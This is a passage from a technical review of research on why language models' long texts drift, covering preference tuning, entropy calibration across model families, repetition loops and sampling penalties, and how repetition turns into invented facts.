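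They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. In another test, the SFT model wrote all the training pairs and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training from the SFT model did about as well as offline training, since both used samples from the same model. But a further round of online training, starting from the model offline DPO had produced, still improved that model. These results fit the idea that samples help more when they come from the current model.

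Swamy and colleagues instead favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple reward model can be learned from fewer comparisons, and RLHF then only has to search among the language models that are best according to some simple reward model. They predicted that the advantage would vanish where judging is no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. It also gave no benefit when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary. A reward model can't estimate that overlap well without knowing the human summary.

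The two-word result doesn't rule out the argument from exposure bias, because one error has almost no chance to cause another in a two-word text. The ROUGE-L result is harder to reconcile with it, since those summaries had as much opportunity to drift as the ones in the main experiment. Even so, a reward model that can't predict the reference summary gives poor feedback, which could cancel any benefit from fresh samples. All of these summaries were short. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage in tasks that require longer planning, but they didn't test this.

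*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect on-policy training to work better than offline training. Coverage measures how well the sampled responses represent those the best model would write. Each round of on-policy training makes good responses more common, so the next round compares better ones. An offline learner that only has samples from the base model gets no such improvement, and the paper proves that poor coverage can harm it exponentially more. In the earlier example, where 0.005% of 10,000-token responses are sound, a fixed set of 10,000 responses would probably contain no sound ones.

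Training on a model's own fresh output can also do harm. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on EuroLLM-9B, with an external reward model scoring 16 responses per prompt. On a set of Danish tasks, offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of where it started. The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which the model learns to write whatever the reward model scores too highly, and then trains on more of it. Online training trains the language model on its own mistakes, but the reward model must then score texts unlike those it learned from. If it gives high scores to fluent paragraphs that drift off topic, RLHF will make such paragraphs more common.

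### The planning argument

To support their proposal that a writer has to be predictable in order to plan, Li and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation s to an agent that acts as well as possible:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ].

Here a is an action, R is its immediate reward, and P is the probability that it leads to situation s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the action has no effect on what comes next, P is the same for every a, and planning doesn't help. If the agent can choose the next situation freely, it can pick the one with the highest value, which is at least as good as a random draw because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

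Suppose an essay can open with either a promise to compare ten bridges in the same way or a loose introduction. The promise earns a reward of 1 if the writer keeps to the plan for all ten bridges and 0 otherwise. The loose introduction earns 0.6 whatever follows. A writer who keeps to the plan with probability 0.9 at each bridge completes it only 35% of the time, so the loose introduction earns more on average. At 0.99 per bridge, the writer completes the plan 90% of the time, so becoming more predictable has made the more ambitious essay the better choice.

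The randomness in text generation comes from the model's choice of tokens. As Swamy and colleagues point out, adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the transition probability P in the Bellman equation is always 0 or 1. Li and colleagues instead treat the base model's own sampling as if it were an unpredictable environment. They add that base models are very sensitive to recent words, which usually predict the next token better than distant ones do, so a single incoherent token can disrupt the text after it. They suggest that during RLHF a model therefore keeps returning to passages that earned high rewards before. This would explain the anchor spans they found, which are passages that recur word for word across responses to the same prompt.

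But an agent can change its own sampling, and it only needs to remove the randomness that would spoil its plan. The essay writer could choose the ten bridges at random, as long as the essay compares them all in the same way. Each token a model draws becomes part of the input for choosing the next, so the model can adapt the rest of the text to a random choice. Its later text must be predictably good, which is a weaker condition than having predictable wording.

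Reward maximization could also narrow output, even without planning. If there is no KL penalty, always giving the top-scoring response maximizes expected reward, even if a thousand others are nearly as good. This would happen even with one-word answers, which require no planning.

### Whether coherence has to cost predictive accuracy

Li and colleagues go further and claim that "under fixed capacity" there must be a trade-off between predicting text and acting through it. Coherence alone doesn't seem to require this trade-off. People write coherent books, so a perfect predictor of human writing would too, with as much variety as people do. It might not write the book the user wanted, because prompts leave many details unspecified. Prediction and action conflict if an agent has to commit to one kind of response where human documents would differ.

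A language model is entropy calibrated when its uncertainty about its own text matches its log loss on human text. Real models predict text imperfectly and can miss this target, and known remedies such as truncation sampling and instruction tuning raise the log loss. Cao and colleagues prove that calibration without this increase is possible in principle.

Braverman and colleagues (2020) showed that applying a temperature to whole texts can stabilise them without raising log loss. Their method raises the probability of each complete text to the power 1 + α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, rescaling requires a sum over 10^5000 texts. The RLHF optimum gives the same distribution if the reward is the base model's own log probability, ln π_ref(y), and α equals 1/β. A reward for whole responses could therefore stabilise text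 without any human preferences.

Cao and colleagues approximate this one token at a time, with a method called future-entropy scaling. The new probability of a token is proportional to

exp[ (1 + α) × ln p(token) − α × H(rest of the text after that token) ],

where H is the total entropy of everything the model might write afterwards. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the expected entropy of the rest is 300 nats after A and 290 after B. With α = 0.1, B rises to about 0.63. Ordinary temperature scaling with the same α looks only at the next token and would raise A slightly, to 0.61.

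The procedure works backwards from the last token. At each position, it picks the α that gives the lowest log loss on human text, then fits predictors of the entropy still to come. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the best α can't make the log loss worse. At the best α, small changes in α no longer affect the loss. Cao and colleagues show that when this condition holds at every position, entropy matches log loss.

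The proof assumes that a predictor of future entropy can be fitted with a small average error δ on new human prefixes. The calibration error per token is then at most about 2δ. Cao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because neural networks fit many kinds of data well, but it may be hard to satisfy. A text with 1,000 tokens left at 3 nats each has a future entropy of 3,000 nats. Guaranteeing a calibration error of at most 0.1 nats per token would require predicting that total to within 0.05 nats on average, or about one part in 60,000.

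The procedure also requires far too much computation to be practical. It needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, or 100 million predictors for the text lengths and vocabulary above. Each predictor needs its own data, which the procedure collects by repeatedly sampling continuations. Cao and colleagues suggest looking only a few tokens ahead instead, though this gives a weaker guarantee.

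The theorem undermines the idea that stable entropy and good prediction inherently conflict. It doesn't strictly contradict Li and colleagues, because their claim is about a model of fixed size and all those predictors add capacity. The theorem also concerns an average, so a model could satisfy it by looping in half of its texts and rambling in the other half. Li and colleagues themselves suggest a system that switches between a predictive model and an agent model as needed, which would keep both abilities but require running two models.

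## Measurements of uncertainty in long texts written by base models

The theory doesn't predict whether a base model's entropy rises or falls as its text gets longer. Researchers measure this by having a model write many texts and averaging its entropy at each position across the texts. Two groups did this six years apart, and both found that entropy rises.

### Early measurements

Braverman, Chen and colleagues reported the earlier results in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), a preprint of the 2020 paper that contains the bound. They gave four models human-written openings, sampled continuations without truncation, and averaged the entropy at each step over more than 500 texts. Two of the models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. The other two were transformers, including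 GPT-2.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Exponential of entropy at step 700 | Rise in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among about 24 equally likely tokens on human text, and among about 61 after it had generated 700 tokens. Perplexity alone is a poor guide to how much a model's entropy will rise as it generates text. The LSTM and the transformer trained on Google Billion Words predict human text almost equally well, but the LSTM's entropy rose more than twice as much.

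This comparison includes little evidence about human text. OpenAI had not published GPT-2's training or validation text, so Braverman and colleagues used several New York Times articles. The level line in their graphs shows the result for a perfectly calibrated model. They did not measure whether human text stays equally predictable from beginning to end.

The average entropy could also have risen by 0.95 nats because every text became slightly less predictable or because a few texts changed greatly. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so text drawn uniformly from it would have an entropy of 10.8 nats. If one text in eight had turned into such noise by step 700 and the rest had not changed, the average would have risen by the same amount.

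Some of the printed samples change subject midway. One continuation by the Google Billion Words transformer opens with Bluepoint, a games publisher in Vancouver. The company's name then changes several times, and by the end the text is about BlueMountain in Redwood City, California. Braverman and colleagues chose openings that had led to unusually long texts, so this sample may be worse than most.

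A forerunner of future-entropy scaling, which looks only one word ahead, lowered the exponential of the Penn Treebank LSTM's entropy by almost 20 points, or roughly half of the rise. Calibrating a transformer made its samples more coherent but also shorter, so some of the improvement may have come from stopping sooner.

A good opening may not keep a text steady for long if the model makes little use of distant words. Braverman and colleagues estimated how much the same LSTM depends on them. All the text more than 30 words back reduced its uncertainty about the next word by at most 0.21 nats, compared with at most 0.62 nats for all the text more than five words back. After generating a few dozen words, such a model bases its predictions mostly on its own output. A modern transformer can use much more distant text, so the opening may keep more influence.

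### Accumulated error and error per step

Arora and colleagues measured error instead of entropy. At 512 tokens with ordinary sampling, GPT-2's error on its own text was 39% higher than it would have been without compounding. This percentage grew almost in proportion to length. If that continued, it would reach nearly 400% at 5,000 tokens, but they did not test texts that long.

They also checked whether perplexity could detect the accumulation of errors. Log loss on human text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per step on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. The first correlation is almost automatic, because they define the error per step as the log loss minus the part that no model could avoid. Both correlations are across different lengths of text for a single model, so they don't show how well perplexity would rank different models by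 their tendency to drift.

The way of choosing tokens made a large difference:

| Way of choosing tokens | Extra error from accumulation | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 0.90 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |
| Unmodified sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

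Beam search keeps several likely partial texts at each step and continues the best of them. The figure for greedy decoding is uncertain because a graph caption in the same paper gives it as above 70%.

These results don't fit well with the idea that rising entropy is the main problem. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 raises entropy but produced the least extra error, and top-p sampling produced more extra error than sampling without truncation. The way error is measured may explain this. After a muddled prefix, GPT-2 and the fine-tuned model that stands in for human writers may both spread their probabilities widely, so the measured difference between them would be small however bad the text is.

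Their quality metrics are based on repetition and vocabulary, so a page of random words would score well. They describe the text generated at temperature 1.2 as the most coherent, but in their printed example the Union Army is holding General Grant, one of its own generals, prisoner. The experiment is better evidence about repetition loops than about rambling or invented facts.

### Entropy over 1,024 tokens

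Cao and colleagues made a much larger set of measurements, on 19 base models from four families:

- Pythia, with five models from 0.41 to 12 billion parameters
- Llama 2, with three from 7 to 70 billion
- Llama 3, with four from 1 to 70 billion
- Qwen2.5, with seven from 0.5 to 72 billion

Cao and colleagues had the models continue Wikipedia passages, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming contest problems, using 5,000 examples of each. The models received 128 tokens of human text, along with the writing prompt for stories or the problem for code, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens.

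Calibration error here means the average entropy per generated token minus the average log loss per token of the human continuation. The entropy is estimated from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens it sampled. A model with a log loss of 2.6 nats per token on human stories and an entropy of 3.0 nats per token on its own stories would have a calibration error of +0.4 nats.

Cao and colleagues generated the texts with the full models but calculated the probabilities with compressed versions, which store each parameter in four bits. This probably inflates the entropy a little, because on average any other model gives a text lower probability than the model that wrote it. The compression also affects the log loss, but there is no obvious reason why it would produce a steady rise over the course of a text.

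The curves over time include the comparison with human text that the 2019 study lacked. Log loss on human text stays mostly flat or falls slightly over the continuation, while entropy on generated text climbs, and the gap widens with the number of steps. This happens in all four families and for all three kinds of text. The same model produces both curves, so the rise can't be due to later parts of a document being harder to predict in general.

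The rare-token model predicts a steady rise, but exposure bias could also produce one. The curves average over 5,000 samples, so, like the GPT-2 figure, they don't show whether most texts drift gradually or a growing minority derail.

### Whether larger models drift less

Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to each family, with calibration error proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent. An exponent of 0 means that size makes no difference, and a more negative one means that error falls faster as size grows. They report approximate exponents for the older and newer families, and in their introduction they round these to one value for prose and one for code. The last two columns below follow from the exponents.

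| Text | Models | Exponent | Error left after a tenfold increase in size | Increase in size that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Pythia, Llama 2 | 0.0 | 100% | None |
| Prose | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | −0.13 | 74% | About 200 times |
| Prose | All, rounded | −0.05 | 89% | About a million times |
| Code | Pythia, Llama 2 | −0.2 | 63% | 32 times |
| Code | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | −0.35 | 45% | 7 times |
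| Code | All, rounded | −0.3 | 50% | 10 times |

The rounded value for prose supports the conclusion that larger models accumulate error at about the same rate as smaller ones, but that conclusion fits Pythia and Llama 2 better than the newer families. At an exponent of −0.13, going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest would remove almost half of the calibration error, which is slow progress for a 144-fold increase in parameters.

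Cao and colleagues suspect that newer families improve faster because of their training data, especially midtraining on higher-quality, less varied text. They can't check this because the developers of every family except Pythia keep the details private. If they are right, some of the stability of recent base models comes from narrower data and is present before any preference tuning.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference between code and prose to the smaller share of rare tokens in code. Their rare-token model predicts an exponent of −0.33 for code, which is close to the measurements. But it also predicts that the exponents for stories and Wikipedia differ by 0.19, while the measured exponents are about the same. With only three datasets, it is hard to tell whether rare tokens or some other difference between code and prose is responsible. For example, a contest problem restricts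 what a correct solution can contain, so a larger model that has found the solution may have fewer ways to deviate from it. Cao and colleagues agree that the link to rare tokens needs testing on more datasets.

The test also doesn't match the theory, because the rare-token model is about the amount of training data, while the fitted exponents are about the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that developers increase both in proportion. EleutherAI trained every size of Pythia on the same data, so Pythia's flat result shows that extra parameters didn't help but leaves open whether extra data would. For Llama 2, the good fit of the lines is weak evidence because each line passes through only three points.

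### What high and low entropy look like

Entropy matters here only if it tracks problems in the text. To check this, Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts of Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations by entropy and printed random examples from the top, middle and bottom of the range.

One of the high-entropy excerpts, at 5.0 nats, starts as a list of flavoured drinks, some with "autoimmune syrups", followed by a numbered heading for a maple syrup recipe. It then moves on to lemons in a garden, magazines that nobody can buy, and Nashville, and its last lines are fragments that no longer form sentences. Another, at 7.6 nats, consists only of letters, symbols and pieces of web addresses and code.

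The low-entropy excerpts are easier to read. One is a numbered list of storms that continues through the alphabet. Another, at 0.07 nats, is a fluent encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*. Cao and colleagues describe the texts in this group as either repetitive or copied word for word from the training data. A copied article is coherent, so very low entropy doesn't always mean a repetition loop.

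Excerpts with a normal entropy of around 2.5 nats per step read like ordinary encyclopedia prose, and Cao and colleagues rate them as high quality. But one of them gives the date of a quiz show's first broadcast as 13 August, then dates an event "the following evening" to 19 August. Entropy per step can help detect rambling and some repetition, but it is nearly useless for detecting invented facts.

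The same relationship appears in a larger comparison using MAUVE, an automatic score of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones. The score drops when the entropy of the excerpts is either too high or too low. This supports entropy calibration as a target, but the comparison used no human readers. It also grouped texts after the model had written them, so it can't show that high entropy causes incoherence. A model that has already written nonsense has little basis for predicting the next token, so its entropy would rise even if high entropy hadn't caused the nonsense.

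### Lower temperature and instruction tuning

If the entropy of base models is too high, sampling at a lower temperature can reduce it. Cao and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 on the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 base models, and compared the results with those of the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Pythia has no such version.

Lowering the temperature reduced entropy and raised log loss. The earlier example with four possible next words shows why both happen. If the original probabilities match how often writers use each word, a temperature of 0.9 lowers entropy by 0.03 nats and raises log loss by less than 0.002. At 0.5, entropy falls by 0.28 nats and log loss rises by 0.11, mainly because the model gives too little probability to "your" and "that", which writers still use.

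The temperature that brought calibration error to zero was similar for small and large models. This is consistent with calibration improving slowly with size, and it may explain why people use about as much truncation on large models as on small ones. This result doesn't confirm that rare tokens cause the drift, because a lower temperature would reduce entropy even in a model that never drifted.

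Instruction tuning cut entropy and raised log loss on human text in both Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. In Qwen2.5, both changes were larger in the larger models, and tuning turned the largest from underconfident to overconfident, with entropy below their log loss. Temperature shows no such dependence on model size.

In the Llama 3 family, instruction tuning appeared to increase calibration error instead of reducing it. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the configuration of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and hope to repeat the measurement once it is fixed. Until then, only two of the three model families support the claim that tuning lowers entropy.

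Cao and colleagues use these results to explain how tuned models can write long, coherent texts even though large base models accumulate errors. But the comparison uses one average over all the steps of a text, so it can't rule out that a tuned model starts with much lower entropy and still drifts upward as fast as its base model. The developers of all three families also used both SFT and preference tuning, so the change can't be attributed to RLHF in particular.

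The measured loss of variety also depends on how diversity is defined. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss on human documents, because a model must cover everything people might write to keep that loss low. But a model that has learned to write like an assistant will give Wikipedia prose less probability even if its own answers are highly varied. Higher log loss shows that the model has moved away from human documents, but researchers must measure separately whether its answers have become more alike.

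### Longer texts and newer models

The 1,024 tokens in these experiments are roughly 750 English words, less than two printed pages. Beyond that length, entropy might keep rising, though it can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It might also start to fall if more and more texts got stuck in repetition loops. But in other measurements, discussed below with the comparisons of models before and after tuning, the branching factor falls as a text grows, meaning that there are fewer plausible next tokens.

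The human baseline may also change at greater lengths. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) used language models to measure how predictable English becomes as the preceding context grows. With more context, a distinct group of tokens emerged that the models could predict almost with certainty. These might include names or phrases that a book has already used many times. If such tokens lower the average log loss late in a long document, a calibrated model's entropy should fall there too, and even a level entropy curve would count as drift.

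Two papers from 2026 compare generated and human text in larger quantities, but they measure other things. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* estimates entropy from how often sequences recur. In human writing, this entropy grows at a stable rate, much more slowly than the length of the text. In text from GPT models, the growth rate differs from the human one by an amount that depends on model size. The paper covers only the GPT family and doesn't identify a cause.

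*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) samples models as an ordinary user would and reports lower entropy per word than in natural speech. The models people normally use are tuned, and their providers often truncate the sampling. Both would lower entropy, which may explain why this result seems to be the opposite of the base-model results.

None of these studies tracks a base model's entropy step by step past 1,024 tokens. The newest models that Cao and colleagues tested, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. Those families already improved faster with size than Pythia and Llama 2, so a base model from 2026 could drift even more slowly, particularly if its developers used more midtraining.

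## Experiments on repetition, meaningless text and false statements

Entropy measurements show how far base models drift but not why. Experiments can narrow down the cause by changing one thing, such as the rule for choosing tokens, the training data or the number of parameters, and comparing the resulting texts. If loops disappear when only the rule for choosing tokens changes, that rule was part of the cause.

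### Likely text and random text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They changed only the sampling rule.

| Way of choosing tokens | Perplexity of the text | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE score |
|---|---|---|---|
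| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Unmodified sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |

A text counts as looping if it ends with a phrase repeated at least three times. HUSE measures how hard it is to distinguish the texts from human writing, using readers' ratings of how typical they seem and the model's own probabilities. Higher scores are better.

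Greedy decoding ended in a loop almost three times out of four. Unmodified sampling hardly ever looped, but GPT-2 assigned the resulting text a much lower probability per token than human writing. Given a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, unmodified sampling wrote about Bolivian cattle that say "Lunch, marge", while beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

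The most likely text can be bad because it can differ greatly from typical text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that sequence would almost never occur, and nearly all real sequences have roughly 60 heads. Similarly, one repetitive text can be far more probable than any one human text, but human-like texts are so numerous that their combined probability is much higher. Holtzman and colleagues add that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing regularly includes words that are hard to predict. They therefore doubted that larger models trained with the same objective would solve the problem.

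They introduced top-p sampling in this paper as a compromise. With p = 0.95, both perplexity and looping were close to the values for human text. Its HUSE score was only slightly higher than that of top-k with k = 640, though, and both scores come from versions that mixed in 10% of the original probabilities. Without that adjustment, the scores would have been nearly 0, because truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero. Top-p text could still drift. In one continuation about stranded whales, the whales seemed to get mixed up with birds, and the rest of the text was about birds.

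*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why truncation helps. It proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in real language. However, a long series of possible tokens can still make no sense.

### How a loop sustains itself

Holtzman and colleagues noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, gave it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

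When sentences were repeated once, more than 90% of tokens were more probable the second time. This held for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. They rose faster for ordinary sentences than for random ones. This helps to explain why greedy decoding is so prone to repetition, since it writes sentences that are probable to begin with.

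Because the experimenters chose the repeated text, this is good evidence that repetition causes more repetition. It doesn't explain why a model first repeats a sentence, or show that a model can never recover. He and colleagues (2021) had found that a model could write good text even after a repetitive prefix of its own, but they sampled tokens at random. Xu, Liu and colleagues point out that a single different token stops the new sentence from matching the earlier copies, which makes the model less likely to copy them.

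Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the self-reinforcement effect by training. Their method, DITTO, fine-tunes a model on artificially repeated sentences and teaches it to halve a token's probability with each copy. With greedy decoding, duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, and duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 22.0%, compared with 1.1% in human text. Perplexity on human text improved slightly. So self-reinforcement seems to account for most of the repeated sentences, but something else keeps many shorter phrases repeating. One version of an older method, unlikelihood training, left even fewer repeats. But the team found that unlikelihood training didn't stop probabilities from rising with each copy, and that its texts often had little to do with the prompt.

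The copying takes place in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw on earlier tokens. Researchers usually attribute it to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current words and make whatever followed it more probable. After ten copies of a sentence, an induction head has ten earlier places to copy from, all with the same continuation.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed in *LoopGuard* that some attention heads lock onto the last stretch of text when a model starts looping. Many models encode position by the distance between tokens, so once a text repeats with a fixed period, these heads receive almost the same input in every cycle. Their method deletes the repeated stretch from the model's cache, where it stores its processing of earlier tokens. This reduced the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops,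 so the repeated text in the cache must help keep the loop going. The experiment doesn't show whether the copying heads in particular are responsible, because the deletion hides that text from every head.

### When a model can no longer escape

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, asked when a model can still leave a repetition loop. A loop repeats the same text, so they could calculate the chance of another copy by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. With unmodified sampling, the model completes another copy with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If that probability stays constant, the model writes 1.5 more copies on average before it leaves the loop.

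With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, the model never leaves the loop, because a token with a probability of 0.95 fills the set of allowed tokens by itself. Truncation was meant to remove unsuitable words, but here it removes every token that would end the loop. Lowering the temperature first makes this worse, because at a temperature of 0.7, an original probability of only about 0.82 guarantees that a token fills the set.

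Chen and Wang tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated sentences and short structured passages up to 200 times and calculated how many of these texts gave the model no way out of the repetition during the last ten measured copies.

| Sampling rule | Passages with no way out, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Unmodified sampling | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 71–100% |
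| Temperature 0.7, then top-p | 89–100% |
| Top-p with a fixed penalty on used tokens | 19–100% |
| Top-p with a penalty per use in the last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Top-p with a penalty per use in the whole text | 0% |
| Top-p with DRY | 0–2% |

The penalties lower a token's score if the text already contains it. A penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability at which a loop becomes inescapable, and repetition can still push the loop past that threshold if the model can assign a probability that high. A penalty that keeps growing eventually makes other tokens more likely than those in the loop, as long as unused tokens keep some probability.

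DRY, a penalty popular among people who run models locally, grows exponentially with the length of the passage that the next token would repeat. It restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks to protect formatting. In tests where six models wrote freely, all 199 loops that DRY didn't stop had at most seven tokens between such marks. Chen and Wang added a penalty based on how many times the same continuation has already occurred. In 1,800 structured texts, this reduced loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0.

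A loop can ruin a text even if the model could escape it. At a temperature of 0.6, removing truncation only reduced the number of structured texts that looped to the 3,000-token limit from 59 to 53 out of 360 for Qwen3-4B, and from 54 to 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing truncation and also raising the temperature to 1 reduced the number to 24 for Qwen and 0 for Llama. But Llama then produced on average only 47% of the items that the prompts requested, down from 66% with its usual settings.

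Penalties can also make output worse, because useful text repeats itself too. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since derivations reuse the same expressions. When users asked for exact repetition, success fell from above 90% to about 10%. Without DRY's rule about length, the new penalty preserved mathematical accuracy, and one of the 1,800 structured texts still looped until it reached the limit.

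All eleven models were instruction-tuned, and repetition still reinforced itself in every one. If tuned models loop less often than base models, it is probably because they are less likely to start repeating.

### Training data or the trained network

The two main explanations for why models start looping are repetition in the training text and the trained network itself.

Fu, Lam and colleagues gave an early version of the first explanation in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020). They approximated a language model by a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Such a model loops easily. If the most likely word after "the" is "end", after "end" is "of" and after "of" is "the", greedy decoding will repeat these three words forever. Fu and colleagues blame words that many other words lead to, because a text keeps returning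 to them, and they suggest merging the common pairs into single words. But earlier repetitions don't affect the next word in a Markov model, so this doesn't explain why each repetition makes the next more likely.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested how training data affects repetition. They sorted the texts in each of five collections by how often each text repeated two-word sequences, divided each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

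Sorting texts by repetition may also sort them by subject and style, so Li, Lan and colleagues also trained models on whole collections while randomly hiding repeated word sequences from the attention heads. This greatly reduced repetition in the output, which is stronger evidence that learning from repeated text causes loops. But it also supports the network explanation, because a model that can't attend to earlier copies during training should be less likely to develop heads that copy them.

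They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two sets of instructions and answers. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, and the other contains tasks made from Wikipedia articles.

| Fine-tuning data | Repeated two-word sequences in the data | In the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia tasks | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia tasks | 10.3% | 54.1% |

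SFT can therefore greatly reduce repetition without preference tuning, but training on instructions isn't enough. Training on the Wikipedia tasks, which were also instructions, made the output more repetitive. Li, Lan and colleagues conclude that the training examples need to contain little repetition. However, Alpaca's answers are mostly short, so the model may also have learned to stop before a loop could develop.

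*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, September 2026) compared 17 existing models. The test starts with two random tokens and adds the model's most likely next token, then repeats this step using only the last two tokens each time. It counts how many of 96 such starts end at a fixed point, a token that the model goes on repeating forever.

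Models trained on the same data gave very different results. Pythia with 160 million parameters reached a fixed point from 43% of starts, but GPT-Neo with 125 million did so from only 5%. Both are transformers from the same laboratory, trained on The Pile. The difference held at every size tested, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters for Pythia and up to 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo. In both families, most models usually arrived at a line break. The Pythia models then kept producing line breaks, while the GPT-Neo models moved on to something else.

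Removing near-duplicate documents from Pythia's training data only lowered its result from 46% to 43%. This comparison is limited because Pythia was trained on the smaller dataset almost one and a half times, which brought some repetition back. The census is also evidence against Fu and colleagues' explanation. Among tokens of similar frequency, models usually did not end up on the ones that the largest number of other words lead to.

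The census can't overturn the training experiments, as Vera Zúñiga acknowledges. It compares finished models that may differ in many details of training, and nobody has shown that its fixed points predict loops in ordinary text. A nine-token prompt can completely change a model's result. The two explanations are also compatible, since models learn to copy because human texts repeat names and phrases, and differences in the network or its training could determine whether that copying turns into a loop.

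### From repetition to false facts

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) suggests that repetition, near-repetition and invention are all "fallback behaviours" that let a model continue when it has run out of knowledge.

One of the prompts used by Ivgi and colleagues begins "The following 25 planets are in our solar system". In one example from the paper, the model correctly lists the eight planets, then adds Pluto and the asteroid-belt objects Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It then keeps repeating those last four until it reaches 25. The researchers count the first eight answers as correct, the next five as hallucinations (false facts) and the rest as repetitions.

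Ivgi and colleagues used 95 such questions, each with far fewer than 25 correct answers. They also took 100 list questions from an existing dataset and made a version with invented names, so that no answer could be correct. They then had models write biographies of 125 people, from very obscure to very well known. The models came from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and included base models, tuned models and versions saved partway through pretraining. Most of the tests used greedy decoding.

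| Change | Repeated facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Fewer | More |
| Longer pretraining | Fewer | More |
| Instruction tuning | Fewer | More, with one exception |
| Higher temperature or larger p | Fewer | More |
| Further into the same text | More | More at first, then fewer |

Larger models also gave more correct answers. But when the questions contained invented names, the share of false answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself after training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, and it made up more answers as training continued. Raising the temperature reduced repetition but lost some correct answers, because sampling sometimes skipped a fact that greedy decoding would have given.

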